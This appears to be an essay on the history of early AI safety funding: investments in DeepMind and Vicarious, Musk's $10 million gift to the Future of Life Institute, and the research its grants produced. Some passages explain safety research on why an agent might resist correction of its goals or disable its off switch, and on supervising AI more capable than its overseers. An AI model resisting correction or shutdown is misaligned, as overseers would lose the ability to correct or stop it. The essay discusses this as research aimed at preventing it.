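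Musk tried to keep Page from gaining control of DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk and Nosek tried to raise money for a rival offer, and that they called Hassabis from a closet during a party in Los Angeles to argue that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis chose Google, even though Facebook offered more. According to Mallaby, this was because Google could credibly promise enough computing power and Zuckerberg seemed no more excited about AI than about virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk probably could not have raised enough without Thiel's support.

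Writers disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. The LessWrong *Book review* says that uncomfortable funding constraints led to the sale, while Hodson says there was "plenty of cash on hand". DeepMind's accounts for 2013 (DeepMind 2014) support Hodson's view, at least in the short term. The company lost about £6.6 million in 2013 and ended the year with £32 million in the bank, enough to last nearly five years at that rate. But the 2013 loss was almost three times all its earlier losses combined, and a serious attempt at AGI would have needed far more computing power than £32 million could buy. Hassabis also disliked the time that fundraising took.

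### The safety terms

DeepMind's founders asked Google for unusual conditions. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Hodson. The agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was developed, and prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes.

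Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner. But neither company published the agreement or the names of the board's members, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, DeepMind was partly supervising itself. Like any such contract, the agreement also depended on someone deciding when a technology counted as AGI, and the board had little to control until then.

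Later events suggest that the terms were weaker in practice. A safety council met at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the guests. Isaacson describes this as its only meeting and reports that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. It is unclear whether it was the same body as Hodson's Ethics Board. Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to spin DeepMind out of Google, which they would have had less reason to do if they already had secure control of their most important technology. Hoffman was ready to put up $1 billion, but Mallaby writes that about three years of legal work came to nothing.

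DeepMind's health division is a clearer example, though the AGI agreement did not cover it. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review the division's work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked for the powers of a company director and Suleyman had scoffed, though DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair defended it by saying that members could speak freely in public. Google absorbed the division in November 2018, with three days' notice to its partner hospitals.

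The limit on military work also ended as a company-wide principle in February 2025, when Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version.

### Vicarious

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010. George had earlier helped start Numenta, a company that modelled its software on the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in perception and reasoning. Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund. They hoped to work out the neocortex's computational principles and use them to build software that would learn and think like a person.

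Many of Vicarious's investors also funded AI risk work. Founders Fund and Dustin Moskovitz invested when the company launched in February 2011. Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz set up with Cari Tuna, led a $15 million round in August 2012. Musk, Thiel and Zuckerberg joined a $40 million round in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind. The couple behind Open Philanthropy had therefore funded an attempt at AGI several years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

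Vicarious registered as a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian legal form that lets directors pursue a stated social purpose even when this costs shareholders money. The form allowed directors to put safety first but did not require it, and no account of the company describes a safety board or a contract like DeepMind's.

Vicarious's best-known early result came in October 2013, when it announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs. It later turned to software for industrial robots. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, and George moved to DeepMind with some of his researchers. Vicarious had raised at least $55 million by 2014 and more after that, so its investors did far less well than DeepMind's. Its brain-inspired designs had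 lost out to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data.

### Whether the investments bought influence over safety

Someone who fears AGI can still make a reasonable case for buying shares in a company that is building it. Shareholders and directors hear about progress before the public. They can press the founders to take precautions, and they may fill a place that would otherwise go to someone who doesn't care about the risk. If the company succeeds, they can give the profits away.

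The donors did get information. Tallinn and Nosek sat on the board for about two years or more, and Musk heard DeepMind's plans at the 2015 meeting even after his shares had gone. Less reassuringly, Musk and Hoffman went on to back OpenAI, which began as an answer to DeepMind. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard in good faith to double-cross him. Monitoring a company may help to restrain it, but it can also show competitors how urgently they need to catch up.

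Evidence of influence is weaker. DeepMind obtained safety terms, but Hodson credits the founders with wanting them, and Mallaby describes Suleyman as the keenest of the three to press Google for a safety board. Tallinn and Nosek were directors during the negotiations and may have encouraged this, but there is no sign that they insisted on it. The founders already cared about safety and might have secured much the same contract with less worried investors. A donor in this position probably did more for safety by choosing which founders to back than by anything they said in board meetings afterwards.

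Whatever influence they had was also short-lived. Tallinn and Nosek both left the board on 24 January 2014, the day Google's directors joined, according to the accounts DeepMind (2015) filed after the sale. Investors in a start-up usually lose their say when it succeeds, because success tends to mean a sale or a stock market listing. This is a particular problem with AGI, because the dangerous technology, if it is ever built, comes years after the early shareholders have gone.

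These benefits must be weighed against the objection that the donors' money and contacts helped to start a race. The objection is strongest for the first round. In 2010 few investors would consider a company with no product, a plan to build AGI and an office in London, and Founders Fund took more than four fifths of the first-round shares. Without Founders Fund, DeepMind might have started later or smaller. The objection is weaker for later investments. By the end of 2013, shareholders had paid in about £41 million, of which the first £2 million was only 5 percent, and both Google and Facebook wanted the company. If Tallinn had not invested, someone else would very likely have bought his 1 percent. The same may be true of Musk's shares, although his talk with Page perhaps mattered more than his money.

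Dowd's article repeats a joke Thiel passed on to her about an investor in DeepMind. As he left a meeting with the company, the investor said he ought to shoot Hassabis on the spot, because it was the last chance to save the human race. The joke illustrates how little the investors' own views of the risk limited what they did with their money.

Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by bringing the best researchers together in one place, as in the Manhattan Project. If that had been possible, backing a safety-minded founder early would have been a sound way to reduce the risk. But it required potential rivals to stay out, and two people who had sat in on DeepMind's safety discussions did not. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disputes this, arguing that much of his own evidence points to choices made by Musk and Altman. The review is more convincing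 about how the race began, because OpenAI's founding owed a great deal to Musk's quarrel with Google. Even so, Google and Facebook were already bidding for AI researchers in 2013, and they probably would not have left the field to a single cautious laboratory for long.

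## Elon Musk's ten million dollars and the 2015 grant round

In January 2015, a year after failing to stop Google from buying DeepMind, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had started the charity in 2014 with Tallinn and three others, and its staff were all volunteers. Researchers at any university or non-profit could apply for a share of the money. Musk's pledge was about six times the total that MIRI lists from the Thiel Foundation.

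### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Musk had been warning about AI in public for months. In August 2014, two months after the CNBC interview about his DeepMind shares, he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how people might lose control of machines much smarter than themselves. That October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Futurism's *Elon Musk-backed Future of Life Institute gives out $7 million* repeated the phrase the following year.

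The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants. Musk was one of them, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which he advised.

The same month, FLI argued in an open letter that AI researchers had concentrated on making AI effective and were succeeding, so they should now also study how to make it robust and beneficial, and could start some of this work immediately. The signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. About 8,600 people had signed by the time of FLI's annual report. A researcher could sign without believing that AGI was close or might kill everyone, which probably helps explain the number of signatures.

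A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. It gave examples of useful work in fields from economics, law and philosophy to computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as intended). It also covered systems that might one day learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most mental tasks, and it named MIRI as a group whose approaches others could extend or criticise. FLI later attached the document to its call for proposals, so it became a guide for applicants.

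FLI announced Musk's pledge on 15 January, and Robohub carried the announcement the same day as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). In it, Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. FLI later said that seeing the researchers agree had moved him to give. That can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had been calling AI dangerous since the previous summer. The letter may have convinced him that respected researchers would work on the problem if someone paid them.

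### What FLI asked for

FLI published its call for proposals within weeks. The text survives on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page. It offered about $6 million of Musk's money in a first round, for work lasting up to three years, and divided applications into two kinds:

- Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay for a small group of collaborators to work on a specific question.
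- Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $2 million, would establish a research centre on AI policy, including forecasting.

Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than just more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Work on current problems could also qualify if solving them was likely to be a first step towards solving long-term ones.

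The call set out four topics for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification could still behave in unwanted ways. The other two were security against deliberate manipulation and ways for people to keep meaningful control of a running system. Lawyers and ethicists could propose work on liability or autonomous weapons, and economists could propose work on the labour market. FLI also invited proposals for summer schools and for events aimed at journalists and policymakers.

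FLI wanted to fund research that nobody else would. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for general running costs, at 15 percent.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

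The selection had two stages. By 1 March, applicants sent a summary of up to 500 words for a project or 1,000 for a centre, along with a rough budget and a CV. Reviewers recruited by FLI then screened these. At the end of March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million and had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals.

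Full proposals, of up to 15 pages for a project and 20 for a centre, were due on 17 May. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them, adjust budgets and set the cutoff for funding. FLI had told applicants that it would judge "expected positive impact per dollar", and it listed eight factors, including scientific originality, the team's qualifications and value for money. The call did not assign weights to these factors, so the ranking depended on the panel's judgement.

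On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners. If there were 300 applications, about 12 percent succeeded. About half of the roughly 75 applicants who reached the second stage won a grant. Some of them withdrew before submitting a full proposal, so the success rate among those who submitted one was higher. According to its annual report, FLI awarded $7.1 million of the $105 million requested, or about 7 percent.

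FLI completed the whole process in less than six months, which is fast for a new funder with no paid staff. The speed left some applicants unsure what research qualified and whether they were supposed to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities. Finalists also learned that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the call had given that figure as the approximate minimum for a project.

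### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority in March 2015. It had been following the grant round from the start, in case there were more good proposals than Musk's money could fund. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. The staff worried that talented academics might lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them away.

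Howie Lempel, who was responsible for Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, reviewed the first-stage applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the June panel meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* page lists the grant under August 2015. The grant was about a sixth of the money awarded.

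The terms of Musk's gift were part of the reason. His contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. If FLI chose many one-year projects, it would run out of money for the first year while money for later years sat unused. Open Philanthropy's grant did not have this restriction, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel also helped reorganise about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule.

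In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the projects it added would otherwise have received money from the round, but it was a little less sure two years later. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Its grant works out at about $148,000 for each of those eight. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants, and some might have found another funder, so the grant probably led to fewer than eight extra projects.

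Amodei's advice may also have changed the results. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed that those ten would not have advanced without his support. Four of them won grants, a slightly lower success rate than that of the other finalists. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that he had improved the selection, but this is weak evidence because Amodei was on the review panel.

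Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Three years later, the grantmaker he co-founded helped fund a round that gave the institute, by then renamed MIRI, two grants.

### What Open Philanthropy learned

The clearest lesson was about how projects fit a funder's aims. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who call their work relevant to AI safety but do what they would have done anyway. In its call for proposals, FLI had tried to prevent this by excluding work that conventional funders would support, but a reviewer can't easily tell from a proposal what someone would have done without the money.

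Open Philanthropy's staff sorted many of the projects by how useful they seemed and whether they would have happened regardless. They did so with low confidence, because they had not studied the projects in depth:

- Four looked particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round.
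- Six were about policy and strategy. Some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have wanted to fund them directly.
- Eight went to people or organisations within effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work regardless.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

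On this reading, the strongest case for the round depends on about a third of its grants. The figure for policy work is low partly because of one funder's preferences, and a funder with different priorities might have sorted the same projects differently.

Open Philanthropy also drew lessons about running a competition. It decided that in future it would ask people from the relevant academic field to check messages to applicants before sending them. It had spoken to applicants who were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants small. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. That gap looks more serious now than in 2015, because the most capable AI systems today all rely on deep learning.

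Open Philanthropy also found it hard to be both FLI's partner and its potential donor. FLI had reason to be frank about weak proposals in order to get useful advice, but also to make the round look good so that Open Philanthropy would give more. Before the second stage, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They accepted blame for a different problem, a misunderstanding over when FLI would announce the grant.

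Lempel concluded that taking part had been worth the money. He was less certain that it had been worth his time.

Many of the people involved already knew each other. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the round, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and five applicants had worked for or been associated with the institute. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell, which then shared staff with Open Philanthropy, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and said the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety groups. Still, some applicants were concerned about who sat on the panel. Dewey later oversaw AI grants at Open Philanthropy.

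### Who received the money

The largest award by far was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That was almost as much as the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI in total. Four grants for conferences and education came to $448,807. If the total was $7.1 million, the other 32 grants, all for projects, shared about $5.15 million and averaged about $161,000, close to the bottom of the range in the call. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

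| Recipient | Subject | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford, with Cambridge | Research centre on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Machines that infer what people want | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligent systems with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Learning preferences from people's imperfect choices | $227,212 |
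| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| AI Impacts, a project at MIRI | Forecasting the arrival and effects of advanced AI | $49,310 |
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | Keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control" | Not confirmed |

About 21 of the 37 grants funded technical research. Around 11 covered ethics, law, economics and strategy, and the rest were the policy centre and the four grants for conferences and education. The boundaries between these subjects are rough. For example, a group at Duke University wanted to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements, which is both ethics and computer science.

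FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. The centre alone received 21 percent. Conferences and education received about 6 percent, less than half the planned share. If grants for technical projects were about as large as the other project grants, technical work received nearly half of the total, as planned.

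Several technical projects tried to have machines learn people's goals so that programmers wouldn't have to write them down. Russell's started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. He proposed treating this as a cooperative game between a person and a machine, which may have different actions open to them. In his summary on the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* page, he wrote that a machine should not conclude that people don't care about curing cancer just because they haven't done it yet. Evans worked on a similar problem. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best action, so a machine observing someone procrastinate might conclude that the person did not want to finish the job.

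MIRI's larger grant supported more abstract work. The Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* page describes simple models of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. An agent would resist by default, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve the ones it has. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) says the $250,000 would pay for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years. Including the grant for AI Impacts, MIRI received $299,310, about 4 percent of the round.

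The panel funded competing approaches. One grant went to MIRI, which used formal reasoning to study machines that improve themselves, and another went to a team in Cambridge that aimed to implement some of the resulting ideas in software. A third went to IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory whose researchers argued that such proofs needed unrealistic assumptions and ended up "not proving much at all". They proposed to shape a machine's development through experience and to test whether it kept to its constraints under pressure. Funding both sides was sensible because the field had no agreed methods. A single donor convinced by MIRI's arguments would have been less likely to do so.

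### Whether all $10 million arrived

Musk appears to have paid through his private foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, a profile that draws on tax records, says the foundation donated $10 million to FLI in 2015. If that is right, the full amount left Musk's control that year. The foundation's Form 990-PF would be stronger evidence.

FLI recommended the grants, and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation sent the money to the researchers' institutions. It is unclear whether Musk's foundation paid FLI first or paid the fund directly.

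The rule of $2 million a year also leaves it unclear when Musk paid. FLI promised researchers support for several years, but because of how its own funding worked, it had to issue one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan their hiring. Musk may have been paying in instalments, which would contradict the profile, or he may have paid everything at the start on condition that FLI spend it gradually.

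With Open Philanthropy's contribution, the programme had about $11 million. FLI awarded about $7 million in 2015 and said it would keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for the areas that turned out to be most promising. Three years later it held a second round, which concentrated on AGI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced the ten grants, worth $2 million in total. The largest, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control general AI. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won money in both rounds.

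Conn described both rounds as part of the $10 million that Musk had pledged. Since his share of the first round was at most $6 million, the two rounds used no more than $8 million of it. The amount may be lower, because FLI's page on the 2015 programme now gives that round's total as $6.5 million instead of $7.1 million. If Open Philanthropy's whole grant was spent, Musk's share of the smaller total was about $5.3 million, and the two rounds together used about $7.3 million of his pledge.

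That leaves between $2 million and $2.7 million, which FLI may have spent on running the programme or on other work, or kept for later. The profile of Musk's foundation suggests that he paid in full, and the gap does not show otherwise. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported a separate $4 million from the Musk Foundation, but that was a later gift and does not account for the gap.

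## What the Musk-funded grants produced

According to Future of Life Institute (FLI) figures cited by Open Philanthropy, the 37 teams in FLI's first round had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops by April 2017, about a year and a half after the projects began. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 33 academic papers from the teams in 2017 alone. Some of these probably appeared before April, so the total at the end of 2017 was between 43 and 76. In Conn's July 2018 announcement of the second round, FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna still put the total at "over 40". FLI does not seem to have kept a careful running total.

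Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, and researchers often thank several funders for a paper they would have written anyway. Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so projects that its contribution had added. Based on their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

### Learning what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, is one of the best-known papers from the round. It turned Russell's proposal into a mathematical game between a person and a robot. The person knows what she wants, while the robot starts with only a rough guess and improves it by watching her. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what she wants, so the robot does best by finding out what that is and helping her get it. For example, a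 robot that sees her make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, rather than learn to want coffee itself.

One of their examples involves office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, then:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone would see the two staples and conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one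 of each is better for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The example shows why it can be a mistake in inverse reinforcement learning to assume that people do a task in the most efficient way. Someone who knows a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it, even if teaching makes her own work slightly worse.

The group also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to find the valuable places on its own. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, teaching did better on every measure. The experiment involved no real people, and the theory assumed that the person and the robot could agree on a strategy beforehand, which the researchers admitted was unrealistic.

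*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up, tested the cooperative method with real people, who prepared recipes with a robot. They succeeded more often when the robot used that method. Many said they had behaved the same way whichever method the robot used, which suggests that people teach without being asked and that the cooperative robot made better use of their teaching.

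*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also from the Berkeley group, applied similar reasoning to whether a robot would let someone turn it off. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to a person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the person decide, she will stop it if it is worth −8, so proposing it is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, but only while it is unsure what she wants and believes she chooses fairly sensibly. It is unclear whether FLI's money helped pay for this paper.

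Researchers still build on both ideas. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) discusses the cooperative game in a study of robots that advise people, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls the off-switch paper seminal but replaces its model with a more rigorous one. AI companies have mostly used a simpler method, in which they predict which answers people will judge better and train chatbots to maximise that predicted score. This leaves out the lasting uncertainty that gave Russell's robot a reason to defer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, had also won a grant in FLI's first round.

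"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" was only partly supported by Musk's money. Russell's own research centre, DARPA and an industry-backed centre for driving research also supported the work, and the lead researcher, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had a National Science Foundation fellowship. FLI had wanted projects that DARPA and the NSF would be unlikely to fund, so one of the round's most successful papers did not fit that aim well.

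### Allowing for people's mistakes

Owain Evans tried to infer people's preferences from behaviour that doesn't serve their goals well. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that he presented this work at FLI's 2017 conference, including a paper on learning from "ignorant and inconsistent agents". Ignorance matters because people act on false beliefs. Someone who walks across town to a café that has closed probably wanted to eat there, not to take a long walk. Inconsistency matters because people's choices change over time, as when someone plans to skip dessert but orders it when the waiter arrives.

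A program can allow for such flaws if it has a model of them. But different combinations of wishes and mistakes can explain the same behaviour. A person who orders dessert may have weak willpower, or may have changed her mind. The programmer has to assume which mistakes people make, and if that assumption is wrong, the program will misinterpret what people want. Learning from people's ratings of chatbots has the same weakness, because raters also make mistakes. Evans later moved on to studying how language models behave.

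### Forecasts and proofs

Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a small forecasting project. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), she wrote that FLI's grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The project planned to compare the computing power of brains and supercomputers, and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies.

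AI Impacts became better known for a survey. Grace wrote *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) with Evans, Allan Dafoe and two others, so the paper involved people from both of FLI's grant rounds. The survey received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). When Dafoe applied for FLI funding in 2018, he cited a recent survey in which the median AI researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He was probably referring to the survey he had helped write, which would mean that one FLI grant produced evidence used in applying for the next.

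Earlier surveys had also asked experts about AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Forecasting Transformative AI* counts eleven surveys since 2006, but only four of them, including Grace's, were published in academic outlets. Her grant was due to end eight months before the paper appeared, so it covered at most part of the work. Other researchers have since run similar surveys, including *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 2017 answers are now mainly useful as a record of what researchers believed before large language models.

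MIRI's larger grant paid for theoretical research. MIRI's researchers, in their summary on the Future of Life Institute's page about the 2015 programme, compared themselves to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. Among other topics, they studied the usual simplification in AI theory that an agent is separate from its environment. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about and could damage or change itself.

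A related problem concerns machines that design their own successors. If a machine acts only when it has proved the action safe, then before building a better successor that follows the same rule, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. The first machine therefore can't fully justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Researchers had found partial workarounds in theory, and the Cambridge project that FLI funded set out to implement them in software.

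In 2016 MIRI researchers described a way for a program to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. This was probably MIRI's best-known theoretical result of the period, but the grant may not have paid for it. The approach had little influence on how companies built AI, since large neural networks don't choose actions by proving theorems. MIRI has since largely given up this kind of research to campaign for a halt to AI development.

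### The Oxford and Cambridge centre

The centre received the largest grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) says the money would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

By early 2017, Bostrom and his co-authors had published reports on what good AI policy would look like, whether developers should share their research openly, and races between developers. The Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge partners also held a workshop on how governments, criminals and others might misuse AI. More than 30 experts attended, and the workshop led to a widely read report in 2018. This was reasonable output for a policy centre, though the institute had other funders and Bostrom had been writing about several of these subjects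 for years.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. Dafoe's AI governance research group, which developed at the institute and became an independent organisation in 2021, still operates. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has also continued.

### Asilomar and the 23 principles

In January 2017 FLI held a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) thanks five sponsors: Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas, and a research centre on brains and machines. Musk therefore paid for part of the event, but the amount is unclear. If the money came out of his $10 million, it would help account for the $2 million or more that FLI's two grant rounds did not use.

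The first two days were a workshop where grant recipients presented their results and debated what could go wrong with AGI. FLI counted 146 participants at the larger conference that followed. *December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) gives a figure of more than 200, which may include people who came only for the workshop. Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence with Hassabis, Bostrom, Tallinn and Russell. The guests also included Larry Page, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Vitalik Buterin and Holden Karnofsky, so most of the people who were funding AI safety, or soon would, spent the weekend with the people building AI.

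FLI had drawn up a list of principles after months of discussion, and the participants argued over and edited it. The resulting 23 Asilomar AI Principles covered research culture, ethics and long-term risks. More than 1,200 AI researchers and about 2,500 other people had signed them by January 2018. Tegmark wrote that the principles had "real teeth", unlike the vague open letter of 2015, because they named superintelligence, existential risk and self-improving machines.

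The Asilomar AI Principles were a real change in what prominent researchers would sign, but nobody could enforce them. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both signed, and the companies they ran went on to compete hard.

California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this a new law in its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), but it was a concurrent resolution, which states the legislature's opinion and is not legally binding. FLI now describes the principles on its *Asilomar AI Principles* page as "formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. Signatures and endorsements show that many people agreed with the principles, but they are weak evidence that anyone changed their behavior.

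### The second round, 2018

FLI opened its second grant competition in December 2017, using more of Musk's gift. It thought that research on the safety of near-term AI was now better established, so it asked for work on AGI. According to FLI's annual report, 181 teams applied for $47 million, and ten shared $2 million. The success rate was under 6 percent, about half that of the first round.

The summaries in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*.

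| Lead researcher | What the project set out to do | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Study AI policy in China, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify agreements | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Extend a mathematical theory of general AI to the problem of controlling it | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Learn the preferences of different kinds of people by asking them to compare options | $250,000 |
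| Owain Evans, Oxford | Test whether people can split hard reasoning into small, separate tasks | $225,000 |
| The Anh Han, Teesside | Simulate an AI race and find incentives that make developers follow safety rules | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | Define and measure how general an AI system is | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teach robots morality through negative feedback from human teammates | $200,000 |
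| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Model how people cooperate without planning in advance | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Infer goals from the behaviour of several agents at once | $100,000 |
| James Miller, Smith College | Write a guide to the economics of goals for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Evans's new project tested an idea of Christiano's for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A person oversees a system with help from its previous version. The pair are slow, but they should remain more capable than the system they are training, and each improved version then helps oversee the next. The scheme works only if people can break difficult questions into small, mostly independent pieces. Evans proposed to test this by having people play the part of the AI. Researchers are still looking for reliable ways to supervise AI that knows more than they do, which is a much more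 practical question now than it was in 2018.

The projects varied in how much they focused on AGI. Hutter, Dafoe and Evans addressed it directly. Stone proposed to adapt an existing method for training robots, and Ermon and Tenenbaum planned to extend established research on groups of agents. The last three projects could have been useful for AGI, but they seem like work that a conventional funder might also have supported. There seems to be no published review of how the ten projects turned out.

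### How much difference the gift made

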